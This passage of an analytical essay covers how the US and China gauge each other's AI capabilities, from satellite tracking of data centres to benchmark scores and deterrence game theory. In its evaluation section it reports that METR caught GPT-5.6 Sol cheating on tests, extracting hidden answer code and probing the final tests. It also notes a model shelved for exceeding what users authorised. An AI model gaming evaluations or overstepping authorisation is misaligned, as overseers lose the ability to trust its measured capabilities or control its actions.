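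The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia using clues such as vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave on satellite images. It estimates that the site had 42 MW of power for computing in June 2025 and 170 MW by August 2026. It puts the site's compute at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

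The data centre with the most power capacity in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee had less power, about 946 MW, but more compute, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents against New Carlisle's 818,000 by Epoch AI's figures. Power is an even worse guide to compute when the chips come from different countries. Huawei's Horinger site has 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 per cent of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who knew only the power of each site and assumed equally efficient chips would overestimate Horinger's compute relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of about two and a half.

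This picture has large gaps. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 per cent. Small sites are hard to find, and a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses Epoch AI's data, counted only three Chinese sites among 86 and attributed this to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of building. Intelligence agencies have spies and better satellites, so they presumably know more.

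Analysts can also estimate a rival's chip output from its supply of parts. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Such an estimate helps American analysts put a ceiling on Huawei's output even if they don't know how much memory it smuggles, because on these figures even a great deal of smuggling would leave it far behind. Schelling made a similar point about large missile forces, arguing that a wide enough margin can keep a hidden advantage from being decisive.

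It is much harder to tell what a data centre is for. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the arrangements between the firms that own sites and the firms that rent them are often secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese site larger than Horinger, but says only that its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and currently intends to use them to run models, not train them. Bloomberg's information came from unnamed people familiar with the plan. A satellite could confirm that the building exists, but not what DeepSeek intends to do there, and DeepSeek could change its plans.

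This ambiguity can cause a false alarm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how China uses its compute, Washington needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which suppliers check who their buyers are.

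### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how well a rival uses them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about how it had built the model. But Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the release revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked. Competitors now knew where to put their effort. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own.

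R1 had cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its hardware would have underestimated it. The news about R1 shook financial markets. According to an article in the Cipher Brief, a national security publication, quoted by AI Frontiers, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised.

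AI Frontiers therefore recommends that intelligence agencies track algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, as well as chips, compute and data centres. This is good advice but hard to carry out, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few files and in the heads of the people who wrote it. Agencies can read published papers, notice which researchers a company hires, or recruit an insider, but none of these gives the steady coverage that satellites gave of missile bases.

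The surprise may have come partly from inattention rather than secrecy, however. The Cipher Brief complained that American intelligence had apparently not gone beyond initial research on DeepSeek. The surprise was also brief because DeepSeek published R1 and anyone could examine it. If DeepSeek had kept the model private, Washington might have gone on underestimating the company for much longer.

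Methods tend to leak eventually. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They conclude that an AI lead rarely lasts. That should only slightly reassure a government that cannot see its rival's methods, because the rival has usually already used a method by the time it leaks.

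### Models that nobody outside can test

A developer has a finished model for some time before the public does, and may never release it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what its users authorised it to do. The same autumn, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026).

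Where the proofs are correct, the manuscripts give outsiders a minimum for what the hidden model can do, though OpenAI has warned that some could contain errors. The manuscripts provide no maximum and are little help in judging whether the model could also break into a computer network. Google DeepMind has also held back a mathematics system, its "AI co-mathematician", which Epoch AI lists as unreleased and without an overall capability score. Outsiders know about these systems because the companies or their employees talked about them. If a developer keeps a model entirely secret, its rivals cannot test it and may not know it exists.

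### Developers are unsure too

Even a spy who copied all of a rival laboratory's test results might not know how capable its AI is, because the people who build and test frontier models struggle to measure what those models can do.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. To measure a model's 50 per cent time horizon, its main metric, METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a ten-hour horizon does not mean the model runs for ten hours.

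METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the final tests would contain. Its measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
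|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The standard rule is reasonable, but a model that cheated on a task may have been able to do it honestly. Someone worried about attacks on computer networks would also need to measure how well a model gets around rules.

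METR had far better access than a foreign intelligence service could expect. OpenAI gave it two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's uncertainty about the model's capabilities was still wide, but it could set rough limits. Based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

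OpenAI itself had trouble interpreting another test of the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple-looking puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, which puzzled its developers because the model had solved hard problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and in long games it also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

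The next flagship model showed an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent on a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing memory. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the first harness to compare companies' models fairly and the second to see what a model can do with its maker's tools. Both scores are correct, but a foreign analyst who obtained only the first would form a very different view of Astra from one who obtained only the second.

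Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, but an intelligence service that relied on the headlines would have overestimated it.

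### How far behind is China?

Rivals can at least compare published models directly, since both sides can run the same tests on them. Many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, while a closed model stays on its owner's machines.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap varies with the test. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months at interpreting photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

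The American government has made its own comparison. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success was

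1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulty of the tasks they attempted by fitting their results on 16 sets of tests. It assumed that a model has an even chance of solving a task that matches its ability, and a better chance on easier tasks. On its scale, a 200-point advantage triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving the same task. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

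DeepSeek's own choice of tests made the gap look more like two months. On a well-known public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model for public tests, or accidentally train it on the answers, so unpublished tests are usually a better guide. CAISI is not a neutral party, since its parent agency, NIST, lists assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" among CAISI's tasks. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to report. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore the better one for this model.

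Even so, experts disagree about the overall balance. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, rate Chinese models as equal to those of the G7 countries and their partners, but rate the G7 group as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

The open–closed gap differs from the gap between China and the United States, although many reports use the first to measure the second because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI's comparison includes closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The two gaps are similar for now because the best Chinese model in that data happens to be open. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, the gaps would diverge, and the open–closed gap might widen while China was catching up.

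Release dates also don't show how long each company held its model before releasing it, and nobody outside the companies knows. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model four months after an American company releases an equally good one. If the American company held its model for three months and the Chinese company held its model for one, the Chinese company was six months behind. If the American company held its model for one month and the Chinese company for five, they finished at the same time.

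### Which side can see more?

The United States can learn a lot from openly released Chinese models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips without needing DeepSeek's permission. Chinese analysts can reach closed American models only through accounts that the companies can monitor and shut down, although the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported suggest this barrier is imperfect.

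China has the advantage in other ways. American data centres can be tracked through air-quality permits, tax agreements and company announcements. Chinese records are sparser, but a local government's notice about a finished building helped Epoch AI date part of the Horinger site. In August 2025, AI Frontiers described security at even the largest American laboratories as "shockingly lax", though possibly starting to improve. It described Chinese laboratories as probably much harder to infiltrate because the leading firms have close ties to the state, which faces fewer limits on domestic surveillance.

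The United States probably has a better view of China's published models, while China probably has a better chance of learning what American laboratories have not published. Knowledge of unpublished work may matter more for deterrence, because a rival has already chosen to reveal the models it publishes. But the evidence for a Chinese advantage is mostly indirect, since successful spying stays secret and neither government discusses what it has found.

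Either side could also try to mislead the other. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten Washington. A state that feared sabotage would have reason to do the opposite, and AI Frontiers suggests that China might spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Analysts who found a disappointing Chinese test result would then have to consider whether it had been released to mislead them.

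### Military software

Military AI is harder still to assess. A satellite can photograph a row of drones, but it cannot show whether they can find targets without an operator. A software update could give them that ability a month later without changing how they look. Missiles with several warheads were easier to assess because a country had to test them in flight, where rivals could watch, before it could rely on them, whereas an army can test much of its new software indoors.

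Rivals can learn something about each other's AI from its use in combat. Arbel and Tokson note that both Russia and Ukraine have used drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But a rival learns of such a capability only after the weapon is in use, and the software may have changed by the time the rival has studied the evidence.

Official statements give little detail. In March 2025 the head of American nuclear forces told senators only that the military would bring AI into nuclear command systems in a "tailored" fashion. The Modern War Institute essay also cites Herbert Lin of Stanford, who finds that promises to keep "humans in the loop" lack a clear technical meaning. According to the essay, AI is also likely to make deception easier, for example by inserting fake pictures into a satellite feed or making underwater drones sound like missile submarines.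 Agreements to inspect or verify AI systems might reveal more, but governments have good reason to keep secret any software that an enemy could learn to defeat.

### Why a test score is not military power

Knowing a rival's exact model scores would give analysts only part of what they need to judge its military strength. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States has to keep up but thinks this argument skips too many steps. Turning a better model into a better drone force requires designing the aircraft, finding the minerals, building the factories, training the units and moving everything to the battlefield. A country with the weaker model could still be stronger at most of these.

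Bauschard would ask whether a leading AI system works reliably outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, whether the military can deploy it widely and whether its lead will survive the next model release. Slow adoption could also delay any military benefit. The Modern War Institute essay notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread.

These objections carry less weight for cyberattacks, which need no new factories. On CAISI's difficult hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent, and CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32 per cent. A gap like that could matter quickly, but an exercise has a known solution and no defender who notices the attack and responds, so even these scores are an uncertain guide to what would happen in a conflict.

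### How quickly intelligence goes out of date

Any report about a rival describes the past, and the error grows with the report's age. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every T months, and a report describes the rival as it was L months ago. The measure has since doubled L ÷ T times, so the report understates the rival by a factor of

2^(L/T).

Four and seven months are realistic values for T. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. METR's estimate of this doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. According to Epoch AI, the most compute at any single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024.

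| Age of the report | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times too low | 1.3 times too low |
| 6 months | 2.8 times too low | 1.8 times too low |
| 12 months | 8 times too low | 3.3 times too low |

The missile gap lasted about four years. If something doubles every seven months, a four-year-old estimate of it would be more than 100 times too low. Such delays matter more in formal models of arms races, because each side also reacts to what it thinks the other has.

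An analyst who knows how old a report is can correct for the delay by multiplying, but the rival's pace is still uncertain. If T could be anywhere from four to seven months, the right correction is between 1.8 and 2.8 for a six-month-old report and between 3.3 and 8 for a year-old one. Fresh intelligence reduces this uncertainty, but capability is still hard to measure. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol directly, and its range under its standard rule still ran from 5 to 40 hours. That is a factor of eight, as large as the error in a year-old report at the faster pace.

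These factors describe task length, which is only a stand-in for capability. A model that can handle software tasks 2.8 times as long is not 2.8 times as dangerous. The extra length might make no military difference, or it might be enough to let the model carry out a whole cyberattack without help. The formula is also based on steady growth, but progress sometimes comes in jumps. An American report on DeepSeek from the summer of 2024 would have been about six months old when R1 appeared. Multiplying its figures by 1.8 or 2.8 would not have shown that DeepSeek was about to master a new kind of model.

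## Can uncertainty alone deter an attack?

Suppose a government is considering an attack on a rival's AI programme. It has used satellites to find the largest data centres, but it doesn't know whether it has missed any, whether copies of the best model are running elsewhere, or how the rival could retaliate with unreleased systems. If a failed attack could be disastrous for the government, these doubts might be enough to deter it.

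The online essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that such a government would have to guess how its own ignorance will change. A breakthrough in surveillance might clear up some doubts while new AI systems create others, making it even harder to plan with confidence. But the essay warns that rivals can read the same uncertain situation differently, so one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

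### When is an attack worth the risk?

Let p be the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, G its gain if the attack succeeds and D its loss if the attack fails. Waiting is worth zero. On average, attacking is worth pG − (1 − p)D, which is positive only if

p > D ÷ (G + D).

If G is 10 and D is 100, the threshold is 100 ÷ 110, or about 0.91, so an attacker that is 90 per cent sure of success should still hold back. China's small arsenal may have deterred attackers in this way. The calculation assumes that waiting has a payoff of zero. A government that expects to lose by waiting will accept worse odds.

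Suppose two kinds of rival look the same from outside. An attack succeeds 98 per cent of the time against a vulnerable rival and 20 per cent of the time against a robust one.

| What the attacker knows about the rival | Chance of success | Average payoff from attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is vulnerable | 0.98 | 7.8 | Attack |
| It is robust | 0.20 | −78 | Hold back |
| It is equally likely to be either | 0.59 | −35.1 | Hold back |
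| It is 95 per cent likely to be vulnerable | 0.94 | 3.5 | Attack |

When robust and vulnerable rivals are equally common, secrecy protects the vulnerable ones, which transparency would expose to attack. If fewer than about one rival in eleven is robust, secrecy protects neither kind. When 95 per cent are vulnerable, for example, the attacker strikes a robust rival by mistake, and both would have been better off if the rival had been able to prove its strength.

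This attacker is risk-neutral, meaning that it judges a gamble only by its average payoff. If its chance of success against a rival of unknown type averages 0.59, it treats that rival the same as one against which it knows its chance is 0.59. Uncertainty therefore affects its decision only by changing the average. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) takes the common view that deterrence is more likely to fail when states have incomplete information. In this example, that view holds for robust rivals but not for vulnerable ones.

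The average can also shift against states that keep secrets, because a robust state has good reason to prove its strength if it can. If every robust state did so, only vulnerable states would still be secretive, and attackers would learn to treat secrecy as a sign of weakness. Uncertainty can therefore keep deterring attacks only if some robust states have a reason to stay silent.

### Why a strong state might stay silent

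Baliga and Sjöström (2008) offer such a reason in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*. In their model, everyone knows that a big power is armed, while a small power starts without advanced weapons. The small power can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

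The small power is either normal or "crazy". A crazy one is still rational, but it might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. The big power may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove gains nothing from attacking an unarmed state, while a hawk would attack even an armed one. An opportunist would attack a small power it knows is unarmed, but not one it knows is armed and thinks is probably normal. Inspectors can find the small power's weapons but cannot tell whether its government is normal or crazy.

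The result depends on how the big power reacts to weapons. Weapons deter an opportunistic big power as long as it thinks the small power is probably normal. If it became sure that the small power was crazy, weapons would give it an extra reason to attack. An armed state may refuse inspections because revealing its weapons could make it look crazy. An unarmed state refuses because an opportunist would attack if it knew the state had no weapons. Without the fear of crazy governments, armed states would show their weapons, and the big power could infer that any state refusing inspections was unarmed.

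Baliga and Sjöström focus on cases where weapons are cheap enough that a small power would want them if it could not hide whether it had them. Two equilibria always exist in these cases. Under full disclosure, every small power tries to arm, because opportunists will attack if they learn that it has failed to arm. Under full ambiguity, there are no inspections, and doubt gives even an unarmed state some protection. A normal small power will then sometimes stay unarmed to save money, if weapons are expensive enough.

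Hawks and doves in the big power never lose from ambiguity, because inspections would not change their decisions and they benefit if fewer states arm. Opportunists can lose, because without inspections they sometimes attack an armed state or spare an unarmed one. All three types prefer ambiguity only if it reduces arming enough to make up for the opportunists' mistakes.

In some cases there is a third equilibrium, in which the big power first sends a message. Opportunists in the middle of the range demand inspections, while hawks and doves send a conciliatory message because they want the small power to stay unarmed. This equilibrium holds only if hawks are rare enough for the small power to believe the conciliatory message.

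Ambiguity can reduce arming without reducing attacks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 10, and it loses 10 if its victim is armed. If it leaves an armed state alone, it loses 2 if the state is normal and 15 if the state is crazy, and one state in ten is crazy. Running a weapons programme reduces the small power's payoff by 3, and the programme succeeds half the time. Success cuts the small power's loss from an attack from 11 to 1.

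| | Chance that the small power is armed | Chance that the big power attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 50% | 44% |
| Full ambiguity | 21% | 60% |

Under full disclosure, the big power attacks 67 per cent of unarmed states and 22 per cent of armed ones. Under full ambiguity, if a normal state is attacked, a weapons programme has a one-half chance of saving it 10, so the programme is worth its cost of 3 only when the chance of attack is at least 60 per cent. When fewer states arm, attackers have less to fear, and the chance of attack rises to 60 per cent. All types of big power and the normal small power are still better off than under full disclosure, because they avoid much of the danger and expense of the weapons. If most opportunists had only a little to gain, ambiguity could also reduce attacks.

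The model fits AI only loosely, because the United States and China each hide their capabilities, each could attack, and no inspector can measure a frontier model perfectly. But the fear of looking crazy has a plausible counterpart in AI, since a state that proved it had an extremely powerful system might convince its rival that it was bidding for dominance. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that real weapons programmes have several stages, and that a state partway through one may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody would risk once it had finished.

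States can have other reasons to conceal their capabilities. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a country facing one enemy that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack to stop it from becoming strong. Under some conditions, the country's best policy is to reveal nothing, which on one account is what Iraq tried to do. Schelling noted that demonstrating a weapon may also show the enemy how to defend against it.

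### Do governments judge the odds well?

Many people dislike gambles with unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg, who devised the formula for critical risk, made it famous with an example involving two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize, even though they have no reason to think the second gives them a lower chance of winning.

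An attacker with this attitude might hold back when a risk-neutral one would not. Suppose it thinks that between 85 and 100 per cent of rivals like this one are vulnerable, which puts its average chance of success between 0.86 and 0.98. A risk-neutral attacker might take the midpoint, 0.92, and attack. One that plans for the worst would use 0.86 and wait, so ignorance alone deters it. But the odds of waiting can also be unknown, and a government that plans for the worst might attack because it imagines its rival is about to build superintelligence. Choices about urns are also weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave in a crisis.

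Planners who are too sure that their plans will work are more likely to attack. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials judged statements such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined". Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 58 per cent of the time. If planners were equally overconfident about an attack, they would put its chance of success at 0.90, just below the 0.91 threshold, when the real chance was 0.58. An attack at those odds would lose 36 on average.

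The officials were answering surveys, and they would presumably take more care over a decision to go to war. No Chinese officials took part in the NATO surveys. A smaller study of Canadian intelligence forecasts found instead that analysts were less confident than they should have been. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

The officials were especially prone to believe false statements. A government that wrongly thinks an attack will work is more likely to launch one. If it wrongly thinks its rival has a powerful hidden weapon, it may hold back or, as in the missile gap, build up its own arms.

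An attacker must also judge how reliable its own AI tools are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that people often expect too much of a technology when it is new and may trust it too little once it has improved. A government with a new AI system for planning cyberattacks could therefore overestimate its chance of success when the system is least reliable.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

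A spy might discover how strong a rival is but cannot remove the kind of uncertainty Schelling described, because neither government knows what will happen.

Schelling thought a government gained little by saying that it might or might not retaliate, as it pleased. The enemy could guess that it would prefer not to when the moment came. A threat is easier to believe if the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over, the other has a reason to row.

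Schelling applied this to American troops in Europe. Even if the troops could not stop a Soviet advance, a false alarm, a panic or a misunderstanding during the fighting might set off a nuclear war that neither government had chosen. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, so nobody can be sure where they will start to slip.

The risk does not have to be large. In Schelling's model, a threat deters if the chance of disaster is greater than

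1 ÷ (1 + X),

where X is the enemy's loss from disaster divided by its gain from getting away with the action. If the loss is 100 and the gain is 10, X is 10 and a risk just above 9 per cent is enough. This is the attack threshold seen from the other side, since an attack that must succeed 91 per cent of the time can fail no more than 9 per cent of the time. Schelling advised using the smallest risk that works, because the enemy may fail to understand the threat, or the disaster may happen before it has time to comply.

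Kluth applies Schelling's phrase to the AI race, borrowing his image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. He compares AI agents that act on their own to matches that spark by themselves. Such agents endanger both sides, but the danger differs from Schelling's threat because the enemy in his examples can reduce the risk by backing down. A state that stopped its own AI work would still face accidents caused by its rival's work.

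An attack on a data centre is a closer match. It could start a crisis between nuclear powers that neither could fully control, and the attacker can avoid that risk by not attacking. AI might strengthen the threat, because developers cannot always predict what their systems will do. Lonergan argues that handing decisions to AI could make retaliation more credible, if a state can show that it has done so. But she adds that it could make reassurance impossible. If nobody can call the system off, an enemy that holds back has no guarantee of safety.

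### What would a failed attack cost?

All of this assumes that failure causes a very large loss. In the table, the gain from success stays at 10 and only the loss from failure changes.

| Loss from failure (D) | Success rate needed | Attack a rival equally likely to be vulnerable or robust? | Attack a rival known to be robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | No | No |
| 20 | 0.67 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
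| 2 | 0.17 | Yes | Yes |

If an attacker would lose less than about 14 from a failed attack, doubt about the rival's strength is no longer enough to deter it. Deterrence through uncertainty therefore depends on whether the rival's AI could inflict a loss that large.

Lonergan doubts that AI can be treated as a weapon in itself. She compares it to electricity, a general-purpose technology that matters because it improves weapons, cyber operations and decisions. Secrecy also makes it hard for a state to show an enemy what its AI could do. If a powerful model runs only in the data centre under attack, a successful attack could destroy the means of retaliation.

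If a covert sabotage attempt fails but the defenders cannot identify the intruder, the attacker may lose little more than time and software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds it unclear how AI will affect efforts to identify intruders. AI could help investigators piece together evidence, or it could let attackers imitate each other's methods. As long as saboteurs can plausibly deny what they did, D is small and uncertainty about the rival's strength will do little to stop them.

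*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defence of the MAIM proposal, calls ambiguity a possible asset. It notes that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. It also notes that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If the threat is part of the reason, attackers are deterred by the large loss that nuclear weapons could inflict, and the ambiguity is only about when the United States would use them. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that poor visibility of AI progress could drive states towards early or mistaken escalation.

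The same is true of an open attack on American or Chinese data centres. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so D could be enormous even if the victim's AI was weak. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could change this by finding ways to prevent the United States from retaliating. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, which may be too slow to keep up. The paper suggests preparing many different ways to strike back, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, and predicts that AI will help find more. A rival that knew about this effort but not its results could not be confident that it had disabled every means of retaliation.

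## When does uncertainty lead to preventive war?

Doubt about a rival's strength can deter an attacker that loses nothing by waiting. But a government may expect waiting to do it great harm. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns that if the United States or China thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, it may fear subjugation. He adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes responded with preventive wars.

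### The cost of waiting

The attack threshold needs one more number, W, the loss that a government expects if it waits. As before, p is its estimated chance of success, G its gain from success and D its loss from failure. The average payoff from attacking is unchanged, but waiting is now worth −W instead of zero. An attack therefore pays if

p > (D − W) ÷ (G + D).

The table keeps G at 10 and D at 100. It again uses the vulnerable and robust rivals that look the same from outside, and shows the attacker's chance of success in brackets.

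| Expected loss from waiting (W) | Success rate needed | Attack a rival equally likely to be either (average 0.59)? | Attack a rival known to be robust (0.20)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | No | No |
| 20 | 0.73 | No | No |
| 40 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| 80 | 0.18 | Yes | Yes |

When W is 60, the attacker strikes both rivals because it cannot tell them apart. If it could, it would leave the robust one alone. Secrecy protected the vulnerable rival when the attacker lost nothing by waiting, but now it protects neither and exposes the robust one to attack. This holds for any W between about 35 and 78. Above 78, the attacker strikes even a rival it knows is robust.

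The formula makes attacking look somewhat too attractive because it counts the whole loss from failure as 100. A rival that survives may still win the race, and the attacker would then lose W as well. With that loss included, the threshold becomes D ÷ (G + D + W). When W is 60, the threshold is 0.59, almost exactly the average chance of success, so the government could decide either way.

The government also has to guess W. If it thinks domination by its rival would mean a loss of 120 and has a 50% chance of happening, W is 60. If better intelligence lowered that chance to 25%, W would be 30 and the government would not attack the unknown rival. Opacity therefore makes it hard to judge both how well an attack would work and how urgent it is.

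### Why rivals may fail to make a deal

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes don't. Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won. War is then worth 40 to each state on average, so both would be better off with any division that gives each of them more than 40.

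One of Fearon's answers is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose A has a secret AI system that raises its real chance of winning to 80 per cent. A will now accept no less than 70. B still thinks the odds are even and will give up no more than 60, so they fight, although a 75–25 split would have left both better off. A could announce that it is stronger, but a weak state would say the same, and a demonstration might show B how to defend itself.

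Fearon's other relevant answer is that a state cannot commit itself not to use power it will have later. This can cause war even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but A's new AI will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent next year. The 100 now stands for everything the two will ever share, of which only 10 is available this year. If B fights now, it can expect 40. If B waits, it can get at most this year's 10, because fighting next year will be worth nothing to it and A will be able to keep everything from then on. A would promise B a lasting share worth 45, but B could not enforce that promise once A is strong, so B attacks now.

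The result depends on how much damage war would do to B. If the damage were 45 instead of 10, an immediate war would be worth only 5 to B, and B would take the 10 and wait. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that.

Promises about AI are hard to believe for the same reason. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese leader who reads this has little reason to trust an American promise not to exploit a lead.

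The problem gets worse as the technology gets closer. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at least as well as people across a broad range of tasks. In each period, each state can keep to an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. As AGI approaches, less time remains to punish cheating. For example, if cheating gains a state 10 points and punishment takes away 2 points a year, punishment deters cheating only while AGI is more than five years away. The researchers conclude that when AGI is near, the only penalties or rewards that may still prevent cheating are those that continue after it arrives.

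### Where the secrets come from

Fearon's account of private information starts with states that already know things their rivals don't. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) that states can create this uncertainty themselves. In their model, two states secretly choose how much to spend on arms, then bargain, and may fight if they cannot agree.

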